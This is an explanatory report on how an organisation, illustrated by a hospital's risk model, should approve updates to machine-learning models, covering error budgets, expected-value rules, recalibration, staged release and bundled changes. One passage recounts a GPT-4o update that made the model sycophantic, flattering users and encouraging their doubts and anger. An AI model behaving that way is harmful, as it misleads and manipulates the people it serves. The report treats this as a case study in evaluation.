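The gradual-decline simulation lasts 200 rounds. Every candidate is 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsens alternates. The number of new outcomes starts at 200 and grows by ten each round. Under Reset, the organisation approved about nine updates, and both measures fell from about 0.79 to 0.72. Under BAC and BABR, it approved about one update, and both measures stayed near 0.78. Blind is omitted because it always ended with a useless model.

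Baseline also stopped the decline, but it failed when the candidates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. With 200 outcomes a round over 100 rounds, it approved about 42 updates and ended with a sensitivity of 0.749. Reset, BAC and BABR all ended at about 0.80. Reset had the highest average of any policy in this simulation, because it tests at a less strict level than BAC and BABR and these candidates gave little opportunity for bio-creep. The case for BAC and BABR is that they did well in both simulations. An organisation that knew its developers would never submit a long run of slightly worse models would have less reason to use them.

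The retraining simulation is closer to ordinary practice. The developer refits the same model every round for 40 rounds, using all the data so far, and each candidate can wait ten rounds. Every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity between 0.95 and 0.96, but average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.825 under BAC and 0.922 under Blind. If 50 patients deteriorated each month at the hospital, that difference would mean missing about five more of them a month under BAC.

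The simulation started with only 20 observations and added five each round, so the original model had a sensitivity of just 0.574. Almost any early update was therefore a large improvement, and delaying one hurt performance more than usual. Most of the 9.7-point loss came from testing at all. Reset, which uses an ordinary 5% test, averaged 0.840, so BAC's stricter error control accounts for only 1.5 points of the loss.

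In the last of these simulations, the developer always offers a model that is 4 points better than the current version on both measures. The simulation runs for 20 rounds with 650 outcomes each, and a candidate lapses after three rounds. Average sensitivity was 0.753 under BAC, 0.757 under BABR, 0.771 under Reset and 0.790 under Blind. Earning back budget helped BABR only slightly.

The preprint by Feng and colleagues gives inconsistent final results for this simulation. In its text, the final difference between BABR and Reset is 4% on average, but its table lists a final sensitivity and specificity of 0.802 for both. The published article repeats the 4% figure and moves the table to a supplement. Feng and colleagues ran BABR with three different rates of spending, so the two figures may describe different settings. The averages in the table, where Reset leads BABR by about 1.4 points, are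 probably a better guide to how much performance is lost by using BABR instead of Reset.

### When the better version keeps changing

All these results assume that the patients and the data stay the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated candidates whose performance rose and fell over time but was always worse than the current version's on average. The simulation ran for 100 rounds, with 300 new outcomes a round. When both versions rose and fell together, BAC made about as few bad approvals as it did with stable data. When the candidate peaked as the current version hit its low point, bad candidates looked good for a while and BAC approved some of them. Sensitivity under BAC ended at 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the original version. That gap depends partly on where in the cycle the simulation stopped. Averaged over all the rounds, sensitivity under BAC was about 2.5 points lower than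 the original version's.

Feng and colleagues therefore advise organisations to check that the ranking of versions is stable before using either policy. One way to check is to track a moving average of performance for every version proposed so far. If overall performance changes but the ranking does not, they recommend testing each round separately and then combining the results.

In *Rejoinder to Discussions on “Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software”*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) agree with their critics that the work needs substantial extensions before anyone can know whether such policies are safe in practice. They stand by the narrower finding that policies that seem harmless can allow bio-creep even with representative data and no drift. The FDA has included protection against "performance decay" among the aims of its research on approving modifications.

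### A budget for an unlimited number of updates

BAC limits errors within a window of time, while *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) sets a limit that covers every update an organisation will ever make. The paper studies AI agents that analyse data and reach a yes-or-no conclusion. One agent judges bioequivalence, which means that a test drug, such as a generic, delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference drug. The agent may wrongly declare two drugs equivalent at most 5% of the time.

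If every new version is tested at the same level, the chance of at least one wrong approval grows with the number of updates. If a version with too high an error rate has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes is 64%. Sun and colleagues instead give each update a smaller share of the budget than the one before. The share for update number *r* is proportional to 1/*r*², so the second update gets a quarter of the first one's share and the tenth gets a hundredth. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total stays within the budget however many updates follow. *Online error rate control for platform trials* describes several methods based on the same idea, each using non-negative weights that add up to 1.

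Their procedure, which they call continual validation, works as follows:

1. The validator freezes the new version.
2. The validator simulates new studies in which the two drugs are not equivalent, covering a range of scenarios such as different numbers of volunteers and dropout rates.
3. The new version analyzes the simulated studies, and the validator counts how often it wrongly declares equivalence.
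4. From that count, the validator calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate in each scenario, using the update's share of the budget.
5. The new version goes into use only if the bound is at most 4.52% in every scenario.

Sun and colleagues prove that, in the simulated scenarios, the chance of ever deploying a version with an error rate above 4.52% is at most 0.5%. The gap between 4.52% and 5% allows for that 0.5% risk. The guarantee holds however the developer chooses the updates, even if the developer learns from every rejection.

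The shrinking shares cost surprisingly little. Sun and colleagues calculate how many simulated studies are enough for a good version to pass reliably, and this number grows only with the logarithm of *r*. For a version with an error rate 1 percentage point below the limit, their formula gives about 24,000 simulated studies per scenario for the first update, 41,000 for the tenth and 58,000 for the hundredth. (These figures assume 40 scenarios and a 95% chance of passing.)

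The formula also implies that running more simulated studies lets more valid updates through. An update whose error rate is half as far below the limit needs four times as many studies to pass reliably. In an experiment with a second agent, which decides whether an online shop should launch a new feature, the validator rejected 30 updates. Twenty-eight had error rates above the limit. The other two were below it, but their rates of about 4.35% were so close to the limit that, by the formula, passing them reliably would take more than 800,000 simulated studies per scenario.

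Sun and colleagues ran each experiment 20 times, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposing an update in each of ten rounds. Without validation, the error rate of the bioequivalence agent reached 9.8%. With continual validation, it never exceeded 4.5%, and the agent kept 82% of the power it would have had with an ideal selection of valid updates. For the online shop, the error rate reached 18.3% without validation. With validation, it never exceeded 4.4%, and the agent kept 96% of the ideal power.

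They also tried approving any update that demonstrably increased power. In every run of the bioequivalence experiment, this rule put a version with an error rate above 5% into use, because it checked only for improvement in power and ignored the error rate. Feng and colleagues guard against this mistake by requiring that no measure fall too far.

In one run, the developer model proposed checking the online shop's results every day, which raised the error rate to 17%. After the validator rejected this, the model proposed a kind of group-sequential test that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence and adjusted the threshold for the final day.

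### Why patient outcomes are harder to afford

A simulated study takes only computing time, and Sun and colleagues can often reduce that by running the agent's fixed decision rules without calling the language model. The 24,000 simulated studies for a first update might take a computer hours or days, whereas the hospital would need four years to collect 24,000 patient outcomes.

Suppose the hospital sets a lifetime budget that keeps the total chance of ever approving a candidate no better than the current version below 5%, and divides that budget by the 1/*r*² rule. To confirm a gain of 2 points with 80% power, it needs about 1,840 outcomes for the first candidate, 4,770 for the twelfth and 6,610 for the sixtieth. Collecting them takes 4, 10 and 14 monthly rounds. The number of outcomes grows slowly here as well, but later candidates still wait months longer.

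Simulation also lets Sun and colleagues know the right answer in each study, because they chose it when they generated the data. The hospital needs outcomes because it does not know how its patients' illnesses will develop. It could simulate patients, but the test would be only as good as its assumptions about them.

Sun and colleagues' guarantee also covers only the scenarios they simulate. They checked their deployed bioequivalence versions on 690 results from other scenarios, and the error rate was at most 5% in 666 of them. The highest was 5.8%, in a scenario where volunteers' responses affected whether they dropped out. This is reassuring for bioequivalence studies, which follow a standard design, but a hospital's patients are much less predictable.

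### Does strict proof stop a model from improving?

Critics say this approach keeps good updates from patients. The retraining simulation supports them, since BAC's average sensitivity was nearly 10 points lower than Blind's. Feng and colleagues reply that a strict policy can catch up. If the test misses a small improvement, the developer keeps working, and eventually a candidate is so much better than the current version that the test easily confirms the difference.

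The square law supports their argument because several small improvements can be confirmed faster together than one can be alone. Suppose the hospital's developers find three successive improvements of 1 point each. Confirming the first alone would take 13 monthly rounds. If each new candidate includes the earlier improvements, the third is 3 points better than the current version, and the hospital can confirm that in two rounds. Even if the larger change doubled the disagreement rate to 20%, confirmation would take only three rounds.

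Catching up depends on the developer building on candidates that have not yet passed. In the large-gains simulation, Feng and colleagues deliberately ruled this out by having the developer always start from the current version, so a missed approval held back every later version. Developers also run out of large improvements eventually, and the last small ones may never pass. That loss was slight in the retraining simulation, where BAC ended only 0.6 points of sensitivity below Blind. The larger loss falls on patients treated before the model catches up, who do not benefit from a better model later.

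Feng and colleagues concede that neither BAC nor BABR can control errors forever without losing a lot of performance. They suggest that human experts do a thorough review every couple of years, with an automated policy approving updates in between. The policy would restart after each review, so its error budget would only have to last until the next one.

This would be practical for the hospital. If it spread a budget of 0.2 over 24 monthly candidates between reviews, a single test of a 2-point gain would take about 2,620 outcomes, or six monthly rounds. The wait would be the same for every candidate between reviews.

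The reviewers would need a way to tell whether the model had declined since the last review. The hospital could keep running the version from that review in the background and score it on every patient. After two years, it would have 12,000 outcomes for comparing that version with the current one. If the two versions disagreed on 20% of patients, the reviewers would have an 80% chance of detecting an overall decline of about 1 point, even if the decline came from several updates whose individual losses were too small to detect.

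## The case for updating often on weaker evidence

The January candidate was right in 30 of the 50 cases where it and the current version disagreed, but the hospital refused it. If its true gain was 2 points, staff kept using a version that misclassified ten more patients every month. The hospital's 5% limit applies only to false approvals, so it does not cover these errors. People who favor quick updates object that a misclassified patient is no better off because the error came from the old version. They want a rule that weighs wrongly approving an update and wrongly refusing one by the harm each causes.

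### The expected-value rule

Health economists have used such a rule for decades. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argues that a health system should choose the treatment with the highest average net benefit, even if its lead is not statistically significant. A system that insists on significance loses money or health. Claxton argues that uncertainty matters only to the separate decision of whether to collect more information.

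Applied to a model update, the rule is to adopt the candidate if

N × v × E(δ | data) > c

Here N is the number of patients the new version will serve, v is the value of one more correct classification, and c is the cost of switching. E(δ | data) is the expected gain, the average true gain among candidates with similar results. It is usually smaller than the observed gain, because chance has often inflated the results of candidates that look good.

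To calculate the expected gain, the hospital needs a prior, which describes how candidates' true gains vary before any test. Suppose these gains follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. January's observed gain was 2 points, with a standard error of about 1.4. By Bayes' rule, the expected gain is 2 × 1/(1 + 2), or about 0.67 points. The fraction is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the squared standard error.

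If the hospital expects to use the new version for six months, it will serve 3,000 patients and classify about 20 more of them correctly. The hospital should adopt it if switching costs less than 20 avoided errors are worth. The 5% test refuses the same candidate. (This calculation and the others for the hospital in this section were made for the example.)

There is still about a 21% chance that the candidate is worse than the current version. The expected gain of 0.67 points is 0.76 points from the chance that it is better, minus 0.09 from the chance that it is worse. Refusing the update would be justified only if the hospital considered an error caused by the update about eight times as bad as an error the update would have prevented. Some hospitals may believe that, for example because a failed update would damage staff's trust in the model. But a 5% threshold strongly favors the current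 version without requiring anyone to justify that preference.

With this prior and no switching cost, the rule approves any candidate that wins more than half of the disagreements. About three in ten of its approvals make the model worse, by 0.55 points on average. The rest improve it by 0.9 points on average. Over all candidates, including those it rejects, the rule gains about 0.23 points per candidate, compared with 0.07 for the hospital's test.

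Technology companies have reached similar conclusions. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, prove that a company maximizing its total gain should adopt any change with a positive expected gain, and that the usual 5% threshold is not optimal. Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2021) studied experiments in Amazon's supply chain, which can include tests of improved forecasting models. They found the 5% rule "far from optimal" there and recommended setting the threshold from data.

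The hospital can collect the same evidence about the January candidate whether or not it adopts it, because both versions can score every patient. Each month of waiting loses an expected 3.3 correct classifications. Waiting makes more sense when a switch is hard to undo, for instance if staff need new training each time. *Uncertainty, Evidence and Irrecoverable Costs* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011) addresses approval decisions of this kind.

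### Many small tests or a few large ones

An organisation that accepts weaker evidence can also test more ideas. Azevedo and colleagues find that the best way for a company to divide a limited number of users among experiments depends on how often very large gains occur.

The tail index, *α*, describes how quickly larger gains become rarer. For large *x*, the chance that an idea's true gain exceeds *x* is roughly proportional to 1/*x*^*α*. Gains above 20 are about a quarter as common as gains above 10 when *α* is 2, and about a sixteenth as common when *α* is 4. When *α* is small, the distribution has "fat tails", and a few ideas account for much of the total gain.

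A small test can detect only very large gains. Azevedo and colleagues show that the value of a small test with *n* users grows roughly in proportion to *n* raised to the power (*α* − 1)/2. Suppose a company splits the users of one small test among four ideas:

- With *α* at 2, the value of a test grows with the square root of *n*. Each of the four tests is worth half as much as the original, so together they are worth twice as much.
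- With *α* at 4, the value grows with *n* to the power 1.5. Each test is worth an eighth as much, so together they are worth only half as much.

The two strategies are equally good when *α* is 3. When *α* is lower, the company should test every idea on a small sample. When *α* is higher and users are scarce, it should test only some of the ideas, on larger samples. The result assumes that the average idea is harmful, so the company would reject an idea it had not tested.

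Azevedo and colleagues estimate *α* from 1,505 experiments at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and find a value between 1 and 2. Bing typically tested each change on about 20 million users for a week. They conclude that Bing should run more and smaller experiments, and that it could run 20% more just by no longer screening out ideas beforehand. They warn against applying the estimate to other settings. Technical faults can produce a few extreme results that look like fat tails, which is one reason they restricted their data to a narrow set of changes.

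Fat tails are a reason to use small samples, but not to approve weak results. When the average idea is harmful and the sample is very small, the best approval threshold is many standard errors above zero. A company testing this way abandons most of its ideas and adopts the few with very strong results.

The hospital is unlikely to see such results. Its two versions disagree on 10% of patients, so the gain cannot exceed 10 percentage points, or about seven standard errors after one month. Most updates to an established model will gain far less.

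Many short tests can be worthwhile even without fat tails. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact formula for the value of an experiment when true gains follow a bell curve. Suppose the hospital can use 2,000 outcomes to test either one candidate for four months or four candidates for a month each. If the average candidate gains nothing, the long test is worth 0.33 points and the four short tests are worth 0.92 in total. If the average candidate is 1 point worse than the current version, the long test is slightly better, at 0.044 points compared with 0.039 for the short tests.

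In Azevedo and colleagues' model, testing one idea on more users leaves fewer users for the others. The hospital may not face this tradeoff, because it can run several candidates in the background and score them all on the same patients.

### Frequent updates to clinical models

Two studies from 2021 and 2022 tested frequent updating on real patient records. In both, the most dependable method was recalibration, which keeps the model's inputs and their relative weights but corrects its risk estimates. The usual formula is

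logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The intercept *a* raises or lowers all the estimates, and the slope *b* spreads them out or pulls them together. As long as *b* is positive, patients stay in the same order of risk. Refitting, by contrast, estimates every coefficient again.

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) used records of 10,948 American lung-transplant patients from 2010 to 2015. The model estimated each patient's risk of dying within a year. About 456 patients joined the data each quarter, and about 60 of them died. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, so lower is better.

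| Strategy, applied every quarter | Coefficients estimated | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Recalibrate intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Test first, then choose an update | 7.2 on average | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Refit | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

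Schnellinger and colleagues report that every strategy improved the Brier score compared with never updating, but the improvement was not statistically significant for quarterly refitting or for testing first. Quarterly refitting also lowered the AUROC and made calibration much worse. It had only about four deaths per coefficient. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had a large rise in creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, so the effect of that input could not be estimated from those quarters' data.

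Recalibrating the intercept was much easier. Mortality had fallen from 17.8% in the data used to build the model to 13.2% afterward. With 456 patients, the standard error of a quarter's mortality rate is about 1.6 points, so one quarter was usually enough to show that the old estimates were too high.

The testing-first strategy comes closest to requiring proof before an update. It used a series of statistical tests to decide whether to keep, recalibrate or refit the model. It made 12 updates, half as many as automatic recalibration, and had a worse Brier score. But five of those updates were full refits on a single quarter's data, so the poor score reflects unstable updates as well as missed ones. When the strategy waited for two quarters' data, its Brier score improved to 0.114 with only five updates.

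Refitting also works better with more data. Refitting every quarter on the latest eight quarters of data gave a Brier score of 0.113, the same as recalibration. An organisation can therefore update often without relying only on its newest outcomes.

The study used each quarter's one-year outcomes to update the model for the next quarter, nine months or more before a real hospital could have known them all.

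Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, included this delay in their study of COVID-19 patients at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York. They built models of 28-day survival during the first wave and tracked the models' performance on 25,677 later patients. Survival rose from 77.0% in the early patients to 89.1% in the later ones, so the original models soon became too pessimistic.

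Their system checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients after every 500 new ones. It updated the model when the average gap between predicted and observed survival exceeded 3 percentage points. At the example hospital, the check would run monthly and cover the last four months of outcomes.

The main model's average gap was 11.9 points without updates and 1.6 points with recalibration. The AUROC hardly changed, at 0.758 without updates and 0.755 with them. For a wide range of decision thresholds, using the original model would have led to worse decisions than treating all patients alike. Refitting worked about as well as recalibration here, probably because each update had 2,000 patients.

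The Northwell system made a small correction when there was evidence that the current version was failing, without requiring proof that each new version was better. Both studies show that this helps when the average risk has changed a lot. They offer less support for frequently approving larger changes, such as new inputs, which can fail in more ways.

In *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) developed a method that continually recalibrates a model. The method starts from a prior centered on the original model and moves away from it as outcomes arrive. They prove limits on how much its average prediction error can exceed that of the original model and that of the best revision chosen with hindsight.

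A simplified version shows how such a guarantee can work. Suppose the hospital mixes the original model's predictions with those of several recalibrated versions, giving the original half the starting weight and then reweighting all the versions by Bayes' rule. The mixture gives the sequence of outcomes at least half the probability that the original gives it. If the hospital scores each prediction by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the mixture's total loss can exceed the original's by at most ln 2, or 0.69. Over a year's 6,000 patients, that is about 0.0001 per patient.

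This limit holds even if the patients change, and the hospital needs no approval test. But the limit applies to the total loss over all patients, so the mixture could still do worse for a small group or miss more patients at the hospital's alert threshold.

### Staged release and rollback

Another way to limit harm is to release an update to a few cases first and withdraw it if it does badly. Bing was doing this by 2013, when it ran more than 250 experiments on a typical day. It often tested a new feature in a small experiment before showing it to more users, and it automatically stopped changes that seriously harmed important measures.

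Sadeghian and colleagues tested this approach for models retrained after drift. Their canary release has two stages:

1. The new version handles 20% of cases until 300 of them have known outcomes.
2. If it has not done clearly worse than the old version, it handles all cases until another 600 outcomes are known, while the old version makes predictions in the background.

The system rolls back to the old version if the new one falls behind by more than a set margin at either stage. At the end, the new version must also lead by at least one standard error, calculated from the cases where only one version was right. A version no better than the old one passes this final check about 16% of the time. January's candidate led by 1.41 standard errors, so it would have passed.

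Even the lower standard requires many outcomes to confirm a small gain. With 10% disagreement and 80% power, the final check can detect a gain of 2.4 points from 600 outcomes, and a check of 300 outcomes at the same standard could detect 3.4 points. Confirming a 1-point gain takes 3,391 outcomes, compared with 6,181 at the hospital's 5% standard, so the hospital would wait seven monthly rounds instead of 13.

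The two stages would also be slow at the hospital. With the update released to 20% of cases, the hospital would need 1,500 patients to get the first 300 outcomes, then 600 more for the second stage. The release would take more than four months, plus two waits for outcomes. In that time the hospital could have confirmed a 2-point gain with its ordinary test, using background predictions for every patient. A live release doesn't produce outcomes faster, though it can show how staff respond to the new alerts.

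Sadeghian and colleagues compared several policies on 13 streams of data, including electricity prices, flight delays and insect sensor readings. They scored each policy by its number of correct predictions, minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When one retraining lowered the score as much as one wrong prediction, removing the canary from their full system improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. Removing it lowered the score on one stream, where the drift kept reversing, and made no difference on the other.

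The canary rejected many new versions that would have helped. On a stream of 581,012 forest-cover records, the full system retrained about 61 times per run, compared with 99 without the canary. Its score was about 14,200 lower, equivalent to losing 2.5 points of accuracy. Releasing every new version worked well because the old ones were deteriorating.

The final check was probably not the main cause. When Sadeghian and colleagues lowered its threshold from one standard error to zero on six of the streams, the score did not clearly change. Removing the canary also removed every rollback and the waits for outcomes, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered most.

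The results depend on how the scoring weighs retraining against wrong predictions. On four data streams, the full system beat retraining on a schedule, retraining whenever drift was detected, and never retraining, but only when one retraining counted as much as a minimum number of wrong predictions, which ranged from 41 to 237 depending on the stream. The scoring also treated all errors as equal, so a hospital that considers a missed deterioration much worse than a false alarm could reach a different answer.

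Rollback is a weak safeguard against small losses, because detecting a loss takes as many outcomes as detecting a gain of the same size. If an update makes the hospital's model 1 point less accurate, detecting the loss reliably takes seven months of patients even under the 16% standard. The hospital would find out after eight months and about 40 additional errors with a 30-day outcome, or after 19 months and about 95 additional errors with a 12-month outcome. A 1-point loss of sensitivity could go unnoticed for more than five years if a tenth of patients deteriorate. Staged release therefore protects patients mainly from large, immediate failures.

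### When the prior is wrong

The expected-value rule depends on an accurate prior. January's expected gain was 0.67 points because the hospital assumed that the average candidate performs as well as the current version. If the average candidate is instead 1 point worse, January's expected gain is almost zero.

The next table shows the expected change in accuracy after a year in which developers submit one candidate a month. Each candidate is tested once on 500 outcomes, and its true gain is measured against the version in use at the time.

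| Average true gain of candidates | Expected-value rule, assuming an average of zero | The hospital's 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.8 points | +0.9 points |
| −1 point | −1.0 point | +0.1 points |

The expected-value rule does much better if the hospital's assumption is correct, but if the hospital is too optimistic, the model gets worse. The 5% test is much less sensitive to this mistake. A hospital that knew its average candidate was 1 point worse would want a candidate to win at least 30 or 31 of the 50 disagreements, which is close to the 32 that the test requires. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends largely on how good the proposed updates are.

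Developers should not settle that question alone, since they benefit when their updates are approved. Past results are a better guide. In *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) explain how an organisation can use the results of many experiments to improve its estimate of each one's effect. This suits a company with thousands of experiments. After a year, the hospital would have tested only 12 candidates, and its estimate of their average gain would have a margin of error of about 1 point either way, as large as the difference between the two rows of the table. For its first few years, the hospital would have to rely on records from similar models elsewhere, or start with a pessimistic prior and relax it as its developers' updates proved effective.

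## The case for fewer and larger updates

The expected-value rule works well only if the hospital knows how good its developers' candidates usually are. People who favor fewer, larger updates would rather not depend on that estimate. They would keep the 5% test and give it larger improvements to judge, since a gain twice as large needs only a quarter of the outcomes. (As before, the hospital's figures in this section are calculations for the example.)

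### Looking, proposing and deploying

"Updating every month" can mean that the hospital looks at a candidate's results every month, that its developers propose a new candidate every month, or that its staff start using a new version every month.

The hospital can test a candidate every month without waiting longer for a decision. A candidate with a 2-point gain needs 1,544 outcomes if the hospital tests it once at the end. With a group-sequential test and a look after each of four months, it needs about 1,890 outcomes under Pocock's design, or about 1,600 under the O'Brien–Fleming design, which starts with a very high threshold and lowers it at each look. Four monthly rounds supply 2,000 outcomes, which is enough for either design. Under Pocock's design, the hospital would approve this candidate after the first month about a quarter of the time.

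Interim analyses similarly reduce the number of patients a clinical trial needs. In *Joint optimisation of interim timing and stopping boundaries in group sequential trials*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculated the best timing and thresholds for trials with up to seven analyses. When the treatment worked as well as planned, a trial with six analyses needed on average 23% fewer patients than one with a single test at 80% power, and 33% fewer at 90% power.

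After the first few interim looks, adding more saves little. He, Cro and Billot (2025), in *Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials*, found that after three interim looks, any further look reduced the average number of patients by at most 1.8%. A very early look may also add little. In a trial of hydrocortisone for sepsis, the first look came after a third of the patients and had a 1.9% chance of ending the trial, even if the drug worked as hoped. Moving that look to 57% of the patients would have raised the chance to 27.6%. Slow outcomes also reduce the savings. If the hospital's outcome takes 12 months to observe, approving a candidate after one round instead of four shortens the wait only from 16 months to 13.

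Proposing costs more. Each candidate is a different model, so it needs its own evidence and its own share of the error budget.

Staff also have to learn how each newly deployed version behaves. But an organisation can propose updates often without deploying them often. In the retraining simulation by Feng and colleagues, the organisation deployed 38 updates when it approved every candidate and about two under the BAC policy, yet those two eventually delivered almost all of the improvement.

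### How often to propose a candidate

Suppose the hospital allows itself a 5% chance each year of approving a candidate no better than the current version, and divides that 5% equally among the year's candidates. The third column of the table assumes that the hospital tests each candidate on outcomes it uses for no other candidate. The last column assumes that it can test several candidates on the same outcomes.

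| New candidate every | Error share per candidate | Smallest detectable gain, separate outcomes | Smallest detectable gain, 12 months of shared outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 0.42% | 4.9 points | 1.4 points |
| Quarter | 1.25% | 2.5 points | 1.3 points |
| Half-year | 2.5% | 1.6 points | 1.1 points |
| Year | 5% | 1.0 point | 1.0 point |

If each candidate is tested on separate outcomes, a monthly candidate gets only 500, and dividing the budget by 12 raises its smallest detectable gain from 3.5 points to 4.9. For every monthly candidate to pass reliably, the developers would have to improve the model by 59 points a year, which is impossible if the model is already reasonably accurate. They would need 10 points a year on a quarterly schedule and 1 point on a yearly one.

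The table uses a disagreement rate of 10% throughout, but a year's worth of changes would probably alter more predictions than a month's worth. If the yearly candidate disagreed with the current version on 40% of patients, its smallest detectable gain would be 2.0 points.

Sharing outcomes removes most of the penalty for frequent proposals. The developers can freeze a new candidate every month and run each one in the background for a year, so 12 candidates at a time make predictions for the same patients. Each candidate then has 6,000 outcomes, all from after it was frozen. The monthly schedule still has a slightly higher smallest detectable gain because of the divided error budget. The hospital also has to wait a year for each full result, and whenever it approves one candidate, the others have to beat a better model.

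The hospital could go further and reuse old outcomes to test new candidates, but developers could then learn from each result and gradually fit their models to the test data. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) describe a known defense of reporting only coarse results and dividing the error budget among all the modifications a developer might try. They point out that an equal division is too strict when most modifications help or closely resemble one another. Their method accounts for the resemblance, and in their experiments it approved substantially more good modifications while still controlling errors.

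### Four small changes in one candidate

Suppose the developers have four changes ready. Each gains 1 point and alters the predictions for 10% of patients. Testing them one after another on separate outcomes takes about 24,700 outcomes, or more than four years.

The developers could instead combine the changes in one candidate, called a bundle. If the changes affect different patients and their gains add up, the bundle gains 4 points and disagrees with the current version on 40% of patients. The hospital can confirm that gain with 1,544 outcomes.

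| Changes in the candidate | Gain | Disagreement rate | Outcomes needed | Monthly rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 10% | 6,181 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 points | 20% | 3,090 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 points | 40% | 1,544 | 4 |

In the short formula, the number of outcomes needed is proportional to *ψ*/*δ*². Combining *m* similar changes multiplies *ψ* by *m* and *δ*² by *m*², so the bundle needs about 1/*m* as many outcomes as a single change.

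The comparison with 24,700 outcomes overstates the advantage of bundling, because the hospital can also score all four changes separately on the same patients. That takes 13 monthly rounds if each change has the full 5% allowance, or about 19 if the changes share it, compared with four rounds for the bundle.

The assumption that the changes affect different patients is also hard to satisfy. A change that gains 1 percentage point of accuracy while altering 10% of predictions corrects the prediction for 5.5% of patients and introduces an error for 4.5%. Four such changes with no overlap would correct predictions for 22% of patients, so the current version must be wrong about at least that many. If its accuracy is above 78%, some of the changes must correct the same errors.

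Overlap between the changes makes the bundle slower to confirm. If overlap halves both the combined gain and the number of disagreements, the bundle gains 2 points and needs 3,090 outcomes. If all four changes alter the same predictions, the bundle gains 1 point and needs 6,181 outcomes, the same number as one change alone.

### Do the gains add up?

Most of the practical evidence comes from websites. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) describes two simultaneous experiments on a LinkedIn page that leads people to a paid subscription. The best new wording raised the conversion measure by 62.3% on the old page layout, and a new layout raised it by 48.6% with the old wording. Together they raised it by 96.0%, less than the 110.9% that adding the two effects would give. The combination was still the best choice, and the team launched it.

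If interactions reduced the hospital's 4-point gain by a similar proportion, to about 3.5 points, the bundle would need about 2,020 outcomes, or five rounds instead of four. Even if interactions removed half of the gain and left the disagreement rate at 40%, confirming the bundle would take no longer than confirming one of its changes alone.

Researchers disagree about how common interactions are. Hosseini cites several studies that found most of them to be small. *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (2026) cites a case study in which Abbasi and colleagues found significant interactions among a large proportion of simultaneous experiments at a large e-commerce company. These interactions often made individual changes look better than they were.

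The hospital can check for interactions in its yes-or-no model before any outcomes arrive. It runs the four single-change versions and the bundle on the same patients and compares their predictions. If each single change alters the predictions for different patients, and the bundle alters exactly those predictions, the bundle's gain must equal the sum of the four separate gains, because whether a prediction is right depends only on the prediction and the patient's outcome. If the bundle alters predictions that no single change alters, the hospital knows which patients to examine. A website's operator cannot run this check, because the changes interact through the behavior of the people who see them.

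Changes to a language model can interact to affect a quality that nobody measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback and memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but according to the company's early assessment, together they may have made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. Standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. No evaluation before release specifically tracked sycophancy, so more outcomes on the same measures would not have prevented the problem. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

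### A harmful change in a good bundle

A bundle can also pass because its good changes outweigh a bad one. Suppose the hospital's four changes have true effects of +2, +2, +1 and −1 points. The total is again 4 points, and the versions again disagree on 40% of patients. With 1,544 outcomes, this bundle has the same 80% chance of passing as one with four 1-point gains. If it passes, the hospital misclassifies five more patients a month than it would without the harmful change.

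LinkedIn had a similar problem when it upgraded its search in 2013, as Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*. The company tested all the changes together, and many important measures fell. By bringing features back one at a time, it eventually found that the losses in clicks and revenue came from removing certain features, not from the main change, a single search across people, jobs and companies. LinkedIn launched the new search with those features restored.

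The job-search site Indeed had the same difficulty with a redesign of its results page. According to Indeed's *Time-Tested*, most measures that moved went down, and the team could not tell which changes were responsible. The team then tested individual elements, such as font size and spacing, in more than 52 experiments over a year. It used what it learned in a second redesign, which took less than half as long as the first and produced some of the company's biggest gains in user engagement in 2018.

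Both cases support testing the parts before combining them. Indeed has more than 220 million users a month to test on, but the hospital needs a way to find the harmful part with less data.

The hospital could make smaller bundles. If it pairs the two 2-point changes, it can confirm their combined gain in two rounds. The other pair, a 1-point improvement and a harmful change, gains nothing overall, so it passes only about 5% of the time. The hospital therefore usually rejects the improvement along with the harmful change. It also doesn't know beforehand which changes to pair.

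The hospital could learn more by running the full bundle alongside four reduced versions, each missing one change. The difference between the full bundle and a reduced version is the contribution of the missing change. After four rounds, the hospital would have only a 41% chance of showing at the 5% level that the −1 change is harmful.

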